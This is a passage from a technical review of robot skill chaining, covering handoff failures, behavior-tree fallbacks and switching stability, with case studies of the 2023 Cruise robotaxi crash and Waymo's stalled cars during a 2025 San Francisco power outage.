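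Pang and colleagues then had a language model write a short program at each handoff to move the arm to a pose from which the next skill could begin. With these programs, the robot finished between 2 and 14 of 20 runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and sequence. On a real thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools DNA samples, success on a five-step sequence rose from 0% to 40%. The skills had not changed, so they were capable of more than they had achieved with plain chaining. But with a standard motion planner, which moved the arm to a randomly chosen start of the next skill, the robot never completed a full sequence, so the movement between skills has to end in a suitable pose.

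In Wan, Fu and colleagues' *LodeStar* (2025), one network both chooses the next skill and produces the movements between skills. A real robot screwed in a light bulb in 10 of 20 attempts with this network and 6 of 20 without it. That difference could easily be chance, although success in simulation also rose, from 62% to 74%. Across three real tasks, LodeStar's average success rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of T-STAR or another chaining method. Part of this lead probably comes from LodeStar's simulated training data, since removing the variation in that data cut success on the light bulb to 4 of 20.

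### Choosing an end state for the whole task

The first three repairs mostly account for only the next handoff, which may not be enough. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot*, describe a task in which one robot arm picks up a block and passes it to another arm, which places it on a peg. The pass may succeed but leave the block at an angle that makes it impossible to place, a problem that testing only the first two skills together would miss.

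The skills in Huang and colleagues' method accept a subgoal, such as where to leave the block. A "chaining policy" sets this subgoal at the start of each skill and learns to choose end states that give the whole task a high chance of success. The skills stay fixed. The method finished 85.2%, 81.8% and 57.1% of runs on three simulated surgical training tasks, compared with 67.7%, 65.3% and 45.4% for T-STAR, which they had to adapt because the original made no progress on these tasks. They also replayed block-passing movements from the simulator on a real surgical robot, and 16 of 20 trials succeeded.

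To find out why the method worked, the researchers changed how the chaining policy scores end states. Success on the block task was 66.2% when the score measured only how well a state suited the next skill, and 76.2% when it measured this for all later handoffs. Success was 61.4% when the score came from the rewards for separate subtasks, and 85.2% when it came from the reward for the whole task. This is good evidence of an arbitration error, because success with the same skills varied by up to 24 points depending on which end states the chaining policy selected.

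### Finding the cause by resetting the scene

A more direct way to locate the fault is to undo part of what the first skill did and run the second again. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) did this in simulation in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, using π0.5, a vision-language-action model that also appears in AtomBridge. They tested 64 ordered pairs of skills, with ten handoffs per pair.

| Condition | Success |
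|---|---|
| Skill runs alone | 98.0% |
| Skill runs directly after another | 14.2% |
| Arm first returns to its starting pose | 82.8% |
| Arm returns and moved objects go back to their usual places | 92.8% |

Resetting the arm recovered 68.6 of the 83.8 points lost to chaining, and restoring the objects recovered another 10.0. Hiding the moved objects from the cameras while leaving them in place made no significant difference. The robot failed because its arm followed its usual path and hit whatever was now in the way, not because the view was unfamiliar.

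The state in which one skill ends can be a good starting point for some next skills and a bad one for others. With a drawer open, five of the nine possible next skills succeeded in at most four of ten attempts, while three others succeeded in at least nine. Pushing a plate failed every time because the arm hit the drawer, but turning on the stove always worked.

Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to design a check that the arbiter can use before each skill starts. They recorded the space the arm sweeps through during the skill's successful runs, and the check tests whether a moved object lies in that space. If one does, a short program closes the drawer or moves the object away. With these tools, language models acting as arbiters completed 91.4% of chains of three or four steps, compared with 84.0% without them. On a second benchmark, with a different robot policy, completion rose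 from 25.7% to 60.0%.

A better check helps less when the robot has no good way to respond. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested π0.5-based skills on simulated household chores. From clean starting states, grasping succeeded in 28 of 29 tests and navigation in 27 of 35. In full chores, the same skills completed an average of only 19.5% of the planned steps.

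Rui and colleagues' arbiter used a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether a skill had finished. At first it counted navigation as finished once the robot had reached the right area, but they later required the target to be within arm's reach. With the stricter check, the robot solved one of ten chores instead of none, but failures to get close enough rose from 23 to 35, partly because the robot made more attempts. The stricter check caught more bad handoffs, but the navigation skill often could not correct them. Most of the other failed attempts involved losing sight of the target or failing to grasp, place or operate an object.

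### Who owns a bad handoff?

A failed handoff can be the fault of the skill that ended, the skill that began, or the arbiter that allowed the switch. If each skill had a specification of the states it must be able to start from and the condition it must leave the scene in, it would often be clear which one was at fault.

The fault lay in how the furniture skills were specified. A subtask was complete once the robot had joined two parts, wherever the others lay, so a skill that attached one leg and knocked another out of reach had still done everything its designers required. The skill would have been at fault if a rule had forbidden it to leave the scene in that condition, but there was no such rule. The drawer skill is an even clearer case, because leaving the drawer open was its purpose.

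The second skill in a handoff is at fault if it fails from a state it should be able to handle. Engineers have to decide which states those are before testing. Lee and colleagues define a skill's initiation set as the states from which it succeeds. This definition is useful for training but not for assigning blame, because it rules out any failure from inside the initiation set, so the second skill would never be at fault.

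A handoff can fail even when both skills meet their specifications. The failure is an arbitration error if the arbiter could have predicted that another choice would do better, such as letting the first skill continue, running a bridging skill or changing the order. Otherwise, a skill is missing, and the failure is a shortfall in the skills.

The same collision can therefore count as a different kind of failure after engineers add a skill. Zhang and colleagues instructed π0.5 to close an open drawer 280 times, and it succeeded once. An arbiter with only that model could do little about an open drawer. Their program of about 30 lines closed the drawer 98.6% of the time. When that program is available, sending the arm into the drawer is an arbitration error, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

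Rules for tracing failures can also bias which step is blamed. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) examined 81 failed runs and attributed each to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. This works well if the robot drops an object and never picks it up. But *ReTrace* (2026) describes a robot that successfully grasps, lifts and turns a plug, but with a grip that risks a collision during insertion. If only failed subtasks count as errors, the rule attributes the problem to the insertion, although the grasp caused it. ReTrace therefore also checks whether an earlier step met its own goal but obstructed a later one.

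*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) likewise reports that the skill that needed repair sometimes ran long before the one that visibly failed. Recording the state before and after every skill helped the agent find it, and success on new test cases rose to 90%. These records show the state each skill left, but proving that this state caused the failure requires changing it and rerunning the next skill. Zhang and colleagues could do this because their simulator let them restore the state at any handoff. Rui and colleagues could not do this during full chores, and had to rely on the vision-language model's explanations of what went wrong.

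## Behavior trees: fallbacks, false status reports and rapid switching

The simulated arm's simple arbiter had one useful test, which checked for an open drawer before each skill. Behavior trees combine many such tests into a single structure, which picks a skill again at every tick. Engineers like behavior trees because they can read the rule for choosing a skill. But each skill returns only a status of success, failure or running, and the choice depends on that status.

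### Tracing a small tree

The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) contains an example of a robot that fetches a ball and puts it in a bin. In a slightly shortened version of the robot's behavior tree, the root is a sequence node with four children. The first three are fallback nodes, each of which pairs a condition with a skill: "ball found?" with searching, "ball close?" with approaching, and "ball grasped?" with grasping. The fourth is a skill that carries the ball to the bin.

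A sequence node ticks its children from left to right. It stops at the first one that returns failure or running and passes that status to its parent, and it returns success only if all its children do. A fallback node ticks the next child only if the current one fails, and it returns failure only if all its children do. Condition nodes immediately return success or failure, so they never return running.

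Each row of the table is one tick.

| Situation | Ball found? | Ball close? | Ball grasped? | Skill that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has not seen the ball | Failure | Not reached | Not reached | Search |
| The camera picks up the ball | Success | Failure | Not reached | Approach |
| The ball is within reach | Success | Success | Failure | Grasp |
| The ball is in the hand | Success | Success | Success | Carry to bin |
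| Someone puts the ball back on the floor | Success | Failure | Not reached | Approach |

In the last row, the robot stops carrying and goes back for the ball, although nobody programmed a switch between the two skills. Every tick starts at the root, so it reaches "ball close?" before the carrying skill, and a skill stops when it no longer receives ticks.

### False status reports

*A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the method's modularity to each node reporting only success, failure or running. An engineer can replace a hand-written grasping routine with a neural network and leave the rest of the tree alone. But the tree responds to a wrong status exactly as it would to a correct one.

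Suppose a fallback node tries a learned grasping skill first and a suction gripper second. The learned skill picks up the ball 80% of the time, and the suction gripper succeeds in 90% of the remaining cases. If the status reports are accurate, the robot gets the ball in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%, of attempts. If the learned skill returns success after half of its failed grasps, the suction gripper runs only after the other half, and the figure drops to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 89%. If the learned skill never returns failure, the suction gripper never runs, and the figure is 80%.

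A skill can also block the fallback by returning "running" forever. The robot keeps closing its hand on empty air, and because a fallback node moves on only when a skill returns failure, it never ticks the suction gripper. Learned policies are prone to this because a typical vision-language-action model outputs another movement for any image it receives. Engineers have to add something that recognizes when the task is done or hopeless. One simple addition in the textbook is a timer that returns failure if the skill is still running after a set number of seconds. A short limit cuts off slow grasps that would have worked, but a long one leaves the robot stuck for longer.

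The usual remedy for false successes is a separate check on the state of the world, such as the "ball grasped?" condition in the ball-fetching tree. If the grasping skill wrongly returns success, the carrying skill starts, but at the next tick the condition returns failure and the robot tries to grasp the ball again. The check is only as reliable as its sensor, and if the grasp keeps failing in the same way, the robot will keep alternating between grasping and briefly starting to carry.

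*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that sorts colored balls. Its arm action returns failure if the hand ends up too far from its target position, but does not check whether the hand is holding anything. A separate condition checks this by counting the depth-camera points inside a virtual sphere at the hand. In one demonstration, a person took a ball away while the robot was going for it. The robot abandoned the attempt about three seconds later and went on to sort the other balls.

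*Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (Cloete, Merkt and Havoutis, 2024) applies the same idea to a four-legged robot with an arm that tightens valves. The twisting skill can finish a half-turn while the valve is still loose, so the tree keeps trying until a separate condition for tightness is met. Other conditions halt the skill if, for example, the arm strays too far from its planned path. The robot used conventional motion planners and controllers and completed every task in the tests.

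When the check is itself a learned model, it misses some kinds of failure. The robot in *ReCoVLA* (2026) normally runs a vision-language-action model and has a library of learned recovery skills. A recovery skill starts only when a second model, which monitors the camera images, recognizes a type of failure that was included in the simulated training. If the failure is unfamiliar, the vision-language-action model stays in control.

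Whether an undetected false success is a fault in the skill or in the tree is debatable. By the definition adopted at the start, it is a fault in the skill if the arbiter had no way to check the report. But in a behavior tree, the designer decides what the arbiter can observe by adding or omitting conditions. If the robot has a camera that would have shown the empty hand, it seems more useful to count the missing condition as a fault in the tree, because the tree is easier to fix.

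### The robot that never delivers

A behavior tree can also fail when every status it receives is correct. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to pick up a cube and place it at a delivery point. Placing the cube has two preconditions: the robot must be at the delivery point, and it must be holding the cube. A planner can build the tree automatically by working backwards from the goal and attaching to each precondition a skill that achieves it, and it may put the location precondition first.

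1. The robot is somewhere else, so "at delivery point?" fails and the robot drives there.
2. The condition now succeeds, and the tick moves on to "cube in hand?". This fails, so the robot sets off toward the cube.
3. As soon as it leaves, "at delivery point?" fails again, and the robot turns back.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the battery runs out or the run reaches a limit on the number of ticks. Swapping the two preconditions fixes this. The robot then fetches the cube first and keeps holding it while driving to the delivery point, so the first condition stays true. To get the order right, the planner compares the order of the preconditions with the order in which the plan carries out the actions.

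Hysteresis, which stops a robot from switching back and forth when a battery reading is noisy, would not help much here. A wider delivery area would only let the robot get a little farther before it turned around, unless the area included the cube.

This is an arbitration error, since both driving skills work and the robot could have used them to deliver the cube. But the substitution test misses the error if we assume that the tree keeps choosing skills as it does now. The arbiter's shortfall at step 3 is then zero, because driving to the cube gains nothing if the tree sends the robot back before it can pick anything up.

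### Nodes with and without memory

The nodes described so far have no memory. They recheck every earlier condition at each tick, which is how the robot detects that someone has taken its ball. A sequence node with memory skips any child that has already returned success, until the whole sequence finishes.

Memory is useful when an action's success condition may not stay true after the action finishes. In the survey's example, a vehicle follows a series of waypoints and succeeds at each one by getting close to it. On its way to the second waypoint, the vehicle is no longer close to the first, so a sequence without memory would send it back.

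In the delivery tree, memory would replace one failure with another, because the robot would never recheck its location after first reaching the delivery point. It would fetch the cube and then try to place it where it had picked it up. Memory would also make a false success permanent, because the tree would not recheck the condition that could expose it.

Designers can reproduce the effect of memory in an ordinary tree by adding conditions, so the choice between the two node types is a matter of convenience. However, the same node name can mean different things in different sources, so two engineers can expect different behavior from the same diagram. In the textbook, a plain "Sequence" has no memory, but in the notation of the software library BehaviorTree.CPP, which Cloete and colleagues use, it resumes at the child that was running. The version that checks everything again is called a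 "ReactiveSequence" in that library.

### What the theorems guarantee

The formal case for fallback nodes rests on regions of states. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, describe each skill by two functions of the robot's current state: the action it takes and the status it returns. The status divides all states into a success region S, a failure region F and a running region. For a fallback node with skills 1 and 2,

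S₀ = S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂)

F₀ = F₁ ∩ F₂

The fallback node returns success where the first skill returns success, or where the first returns failure and the second returns success. It returns failure only where both skills return failure.

These formulas give the status returned from a given state. The survey also summarizes theorems about where the robot ends up. Suppose a docking skill reaches the charger from anywhere within two meters and returns failure everywhere else, and a second skill drives from anywhere in the room to within two meters of the charger. A fallback node that tries docking first and driving second then reaches the charger from anywhere in the room, which neither skill could do alone. The designer can prove that the combination works without examining how either skill works internally.

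The proof requires each skill to reach its goal in limited time from every state in its stated region, and its action and status to depend only on the current state. The docking skill must also return failure wherever it would not work, and the driving skill must end where the docking skill can start, which is the handoff problem again.

Learned policies can break all of these. Engineers usually know a learned skill's region only from test runs, which cover a sample of states. Some policies choose their movements partly at random or depend on earlier images. If a skill never returns failure, F₁ is empty and the first formula reduces to S₀ = S₁, so the fallback adds nothing. If a skill falsely returns success, S₁ and therefore S₀ contain states in which the job is not done. But the survey cites work that adds an unreliable learned skill to a tree while preserving some guarantees for the whole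 tree.

Ögren and Sprague also assume that the robot's equations of motion have exactly one solution. The delivery robot violates this assumption if we imagine the ticks coming infinitely fast. The tree sends the robot out when it is just inside the delivery area and back in when it is just outside, so no path can obey both commands. With ticks at ordinary intervals, the robot chatters across the boundary.

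### Sound skills, unstable switching

Switching can go wrong even when the equations have a single solution and every skill works. Control engineers study this problem in the field of switched systems. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, point out that a system can diverge when it switches between subsystems that each settle down quickly on their own.

A small example shows how. Let x₁ and x₂ measure how far a machine is from its target in two respects, so that both should shrink to zero. Each of two skills changes them by the rule x′ = Ax, with

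A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Under skill 1, for instance, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 10x₂.

The −1 entries multiply the state by e^(−t) over a time t, while the other entries move it clockwise around an ellipse at √1000, or about 31.6, radians per unit of time. Skill 1's ellipse is √10, or about 3.16, times as tall as it is wide, and skill 2's is the same shape turned 90 degrees. If either skill runs alone, the state spirals in to the target, completing a turn in about 0.2 time units and ending each turn 18% closer to the target than it began.

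Suppose the arbiter instead uses skill 2 in the first and third quadrants, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and skill 1 in the other two. The state starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. Without the shrinking, skill 2 would move it along the wide ellipse to the horizontal axis, at a distance of 3.16 from the target. Skill 1 would then move it along the tall ellipse to the vertical axis, at a distance of 3.16 × 3.16 = 10. Two more quarter turns would bring the distance to 100. The shrinking over the whole turn multiplies this by 0.82, so the state ends up about 82 times as far from the target as it began.

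Each skill moves the state outward on half of its ellipse and inward on the other half, and this arbiter uses only the outward halves. If the two skills swap quadrants, the state shrinks about 122-fold per turn instead of growing. A behavior tree can implement either rule with a single condition node. Both skills would return "running" throughout, so their statuses would not reveal the failure.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) describes a test that detects this kind of fault. The engineer assigns each skill a measure of energy that never rises while that skill runs. A system that starts near its target stays near it if each skill's energy, every time the skill restarts, is no higher than when the skill last stopped. A later journal paper, *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998), also covers the method.

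In the example, x₁² + 10x₂² can serve as the energy for skill 2. The energy is 10 when the skill first starts, about 9 when it stops, and about 820 when it starts again a quarter turn later. The whole increase happens while skill 2 is off, so no test of skill 2 alone could reveal it.

### Waiting before switching

The simplest remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the arbiter must leave each skill running before it switches again. Lin and Antsaklis state that if every skill settles exponentially on its own, some dwell time is always long enough.

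In the example we can work it out. While a skill runs for a time t, its ellipse can enlarge the state by at most √10, and the shrinking multiplies it by e^(−t). Each run therefore multiplies the distance from the target by at most

√10 × e^(−t)

This is less than 1 when t is greater than ln √10, or about 1.15 time units. The limit is nearly exact, since an arbiter that switched every 1.14 units, at the worst moments, would increase the distance by about 0.9% with every switch.

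The dwell time makes the arbiter about 23 times slower to react than the quadrant rule, which switched every 0.05 time units. If the unit is a second, a robot that has just changed skills cannot change again for more than a second, even if a person steps in front of it. This loses much of the appeal of behavior trees, since an ordinary tree can switch at any tick.

A looser rule constrains only the average time between switches. Lin and Antsaklis allow up to N₀ + t/τ switches in a time t, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ permits an occasional burst. In the example, τ must again exceed 1.15. The robot can then react immediately to an emergency if emergencies are rare, but a burst of switches may push it away from its target for a while.

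Stopping a skill immediately may be unsafe for other reasons. In a dissertation with the same title as the humanoid paper, Calvert (2026) argues that a robot halfway through a doorway cannot just stop what it is doing. It needs an abort maneuver suited to its current position, and restarting at the root of a tree does not provide one. A fallback maneuver can itself cause harm, as a robotaxi's did in San Francisco in October 2023.

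### Learned skills in recent robots

*CABTO* (2026) observes that most methods for generating behavior trees take the skills as given. It uses language models to search for suitable control policies as well, and was tested on seven sets of manipulation tasks. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a language model is the arbiter, and each skill it can call is a small behavior tree written in advance.

The humanoid system is also mainly hand-built, although Calvert added a node that runs a learned policy for motions such as dancing or walking through a door. The system keeps a pointer to the next action, whereas a standard behavior tree starts each tick at the root. An operator can move the pointer like the cursor in a text editor.

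Calvert's repeated door trials produced no failures at all.

| Robot and task | Successes | Highest failure rate consistent with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex: approach and open a push door | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Alex: approach and open a pull door | 12 of 12 | 22% |
| Unitree H1-2: open a pull door from a standing start | 32 of 32 | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the number of trials, and a dozen successes can rule out only a little. Calvert ended each series before anything had failed. The trials also left out the hardest part, walking through the doorway, because the walking controller was unreliable and a fall could have wrecked the robot. In July 2024 an earlier robot, Nadia, had walked through two doors in a row and fallen at the third.

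Calvert blames the walking controller for this weakness more than the behavior system, which would make it a skill error. That is plausible, but the trials cannot confirm it, because the tree decides when the door is open far enough to start walking, and nobody repeated the step where a poor decision would matter.

The robots handled interference well. In a March 2026 run, a person made Alex lose its grip on the door handle four times and then stood in the doorway. Alex opened the door on its fifth attempt, waited for the person to move, and got through after 65 seconds. The arbiter worked correctly in this run, with fallback and condition nodes producing the retries and the wait.

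*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) estimates that long sequences with one weak node succeed about 34% of the time. A sequence of nine skills that each work 95% of the time and one that works 54% of the time would have the same success rate. The paper recommends estimating this rate during planning and escalating the weak nodes.

### Can an engineer audit a readable tree?

Ögren and Sprague argue that an operator can see why a robot is doing something by reading up the branch from the active skill. For example, the robot is moving to the object to get near it, so that it can grip the object and then take it to the goal. Given a record of the statuses, an engineer can also recompute which skill the tree should have picked at every tick. Few other arbiters allow this, and a language model does not. BT-Agent makes the narrower claim that developers can review the logic inside each skill separately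 from the model's choices.

The readability of behavior trees has limits. In comparing them with state machines, Iovino and colleagues counted the boxes and arrows a reader has to follow. A state machine has an arrow for every possible switch between skills. With ten skills, a tree has about 69 elements, while a state machine in which every skill can lead to every other has about 144. But if the robot only has to follow a fixed order, the state machine needs about 54. The count also measures only size. The delivery tree that works and the one that chatters have the same number of elements, and both look sensible to a reader because they require the robot to be at the delivery point and have the cube before placing it. Calvert used trees of up to 178 nodes and doubts that they could grow much larger without changes to the software.

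To check whether a status was true, an engineer needs a record of what happened that is separate from the tree. Calvert's team logs the robot's camera data and can later rerun the tree on it, using a simulation that moves the robot's body but leaves out forces. Calvert reports that they can very often reproduce and fix bugs this way. This comes close to auditing the arbiter by itself, because the sensor data stay the same while the engineer changes the logic. Without forces, however, the simulation cannot show whether a different choice would have kept the robot on its feet.

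The designer also decides how much of the decision-making to put in the tree. In the textbook's Pac-Man example, the tree chooses between eating pills and avoiding ghosts, but the choice of which corridor to flee down is probably best left inside the "avoid ghosts" skill. Colledanchise and Ögren say that designers have to settle this case by case. If a leaf is a vision-language-action model, that single leaf may cover finding an object, choosing a grip and trying again after a slip. The tree would still be easy to read, but it would leave out most of the choices that an auditor cares about.

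## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023: choosing the wrong maneuver

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath. Pulling over was a safety maneuver, and the software carried it out much as its engineers had intended, but the car should have stayed where it was.

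Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. In January 2024, the company filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, together with a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with officials (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines scattered through the two reports and criticized the car's design.

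### The crash second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

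The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
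| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control activates |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The pullover dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and it might have dragged her much farther. According to the law firm's report, Cruise's chief executive told colleagues the next day that the cars were programmed to look for a safe place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

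A check for mechanical trouble ended the pullover. This limited the harm, but the check did not detect that a person was under the car. Cruise's software monitors the car for malfunctions and sorts them into five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car finishes its shift, and in the most serious, it stops quickly in its lane. Here the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction. Exponent calls the result an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that it was gradual. The car took three seconds to stop from 7.7 mph or less, although it had stopped from 18.6 mph in 1.78 seconds after the impact.

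### From a lost track to a pullover

The error began with tracking. The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. After that it recognized her only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. By then she was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane.

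The collision detection system then had to identify which part of the car had hit something. It used the latest tracking data, which put the pedestrian in the wrong place, and labeled the collision a side impact.

That label determined the maneuver, because the system ranks each collision by severity, using the type of object, the place of impact and other information. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but for a side impact it ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the curb and stops.

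The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not accept the location and drove on. In the language of options, the pullover's termination condition was met before the pullover began, but not according to the map that the arbiter and the skill both used.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as built, but their inputs were wrong. Koopman calls such cases "functional insufficiencies", a term from an international safety standard for designs that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

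The public record does not show how much of this logic was learned. Exponent says the model that predicts how other road users will move is based on deep learning. The collision system it describes has a threshold for detecting contact and a prescribed maneuver for each level of severity, which resembles a set of hand-written rules. But Cruise blacked out the tables and most of the details. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complains that the redactions conceal even the number of cameras on the car. Most likely, a hand-written arbiter acted on the output of partly learned perception.

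### Which single correction would have prevented the dragging?

We can test each possible verdict by correcting only one thing and asking whether the car would still have dragged the pedestrian. Some answers in the table come directly from Exponent's findings, and we inferred the others from them.

| Single correction | Would it have prevented the dragging? | Where the correction lies |
|---|---|---|
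| Brake the moment she lands in the lane | Yes, by avoiding the collision | Perception and planning |
| Keep recognizing her as a pedestrian | No | Perception |
| Track her position correctly | Yes | Perception |
| Stay put after hitting anything that may be a person | Yes | Arbiter |
| Wait for a remote operator before moving | Probably | Arbiter |
| Label the edge of the lane correctly | Probably | Map |
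| End the pullover when traction control activates | No, but it would have been shorter | Skill |

The second row shows that recognizing the woman as a human being would not have changed the maneuver, because the collision system treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Cruise's chief legal officer described the main concern of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as roughly that the car had failed to recognize a human being. The woman's position mattered because it determined the label "side impact", which Exponent names as the root cause of the dragging.

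Avoiding the collision would have been much harder. Allowing for brake delay, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not plan for one.

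The pullover skill is harder to blame. Traction control activated about two seconds after the car began to move, so even an instant stop at that point would have come too late to prevent the dragging. Checking for anything under the car before setting off would have prevented it, but that check would determine when the skill may start, so engineers could build it into either the skill or the arbiter.

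Any one of several corrections would have been enough, so this test cannot identify a single cause. Exponent likewise says that the incident as a whole has no single root cause. The substitution test gives a more definite result. An emergency stop was available and would have done better, so the pullover was an arbitration error.

The arbiter relied on perception's false label more than the evidence in the car justified. A sensible rule for choosing a maneuver allows for labels that may be wrong. Suppose staying put causes 1 unit of harm, by blocking traffic, and pulling over with a person under the car causes 1,000. Pulling over is then the better choice only if fewer than one in 1,000 crashes labeled as side impacts leave a person under the car. The car's data also gave reason to doubt this label. The car had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, lost track of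 her, and then hit something it could not identify. Koopman argues that this history alone should have kept the car still until a remote operator approved a move.

### The "minimal risk condition"

Cruise told the DMV that the collision had triggered a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, the automotive industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, where it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name overstates what the definition requires. The risk need not be the lowest possible, and safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope.

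The definition also gives an arbiter little help in choosing between an emergency stop and a pullover. Both end with a stationary car, so both can satisfy it. It refers to the risk of a crash, but the greatest danger here was to someone the car had already hit. Such maneuvers, like the last child of a fallback node, run when normal operation has broken down, often in situations that engineers have had little chance to test. Koopman's minimum requirement is that the software establish where every vulnerable person is, including under the car, before the car moves at all.

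Koopman also recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. The law firm could not confirm this account because neither operator gave it an interview. Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning also cast doubt on it, because they say the remote team had called the crash a "minor collision". Waiting would have given the operators a chance to prevent the dragging, but they would still have had to judge the scene correctly.

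A car that stays put can also block traffic. Two months before the crash, a line of stalled Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise's engineers to get cars out of traffic quickly.

### The recall

Cruise took several hours to discover that the car had moved a second time. Three minutes after the crash, the car transmitted a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the pullover. Auditing an arbiter requires a record of what happened after its decision, which this video did not include. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer noticed the movement in data from the remote assistance center and alerted colleagues. In meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise played or tried to play a longer video but did not point out the dragging. The DMV suspended the company's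 driverless permits on October 24, partly because of this omission.

In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that 100% of the units had the defect, although Exponent found no software fault a month later. The two statements are compatible because the software worked as designed in every unit, but the design was inadequate. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and said that a car with the new version would have remained stationary on October 2.

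The remedy therefore changed the choice of maneuver, and the recall describes no change to the pullover itself. But the same subsystem detects a collision and selects the response, so Cruise's engineers may have improved how it locates an impact, changed the rule that then selects the maneuver, or both. The remedy repaired an arbitration error if the whole subsystem counts as the arbiter, but it may have repaired perception if only the rule does.

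Before the recall, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to see how often the problem could recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, and it came after a little over five million miles. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision within five million miles would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. At one in 100 million, it would be 5%. A single event is weak evidence, but this one fits the higher rate better.

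Even at the high end of the range, such collisions are too rare for ordinary road testing to find. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Engineers therefore have to look for these errors by simulating collisions and deliberately giving the arbiter wrong labels.

### Waymo's stalled cars

Waiting for a remote operator can also go wrong, as it did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power failure affected as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopping in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

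Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cars usually proceed once they have this advice, and that Waymo had not yet explained why so many stayed stuck. A day later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The requests piled up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

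Requests for remote help can back up suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 10 a minute, each car gets an answer almost immediately. If a blackout raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes for an answer.

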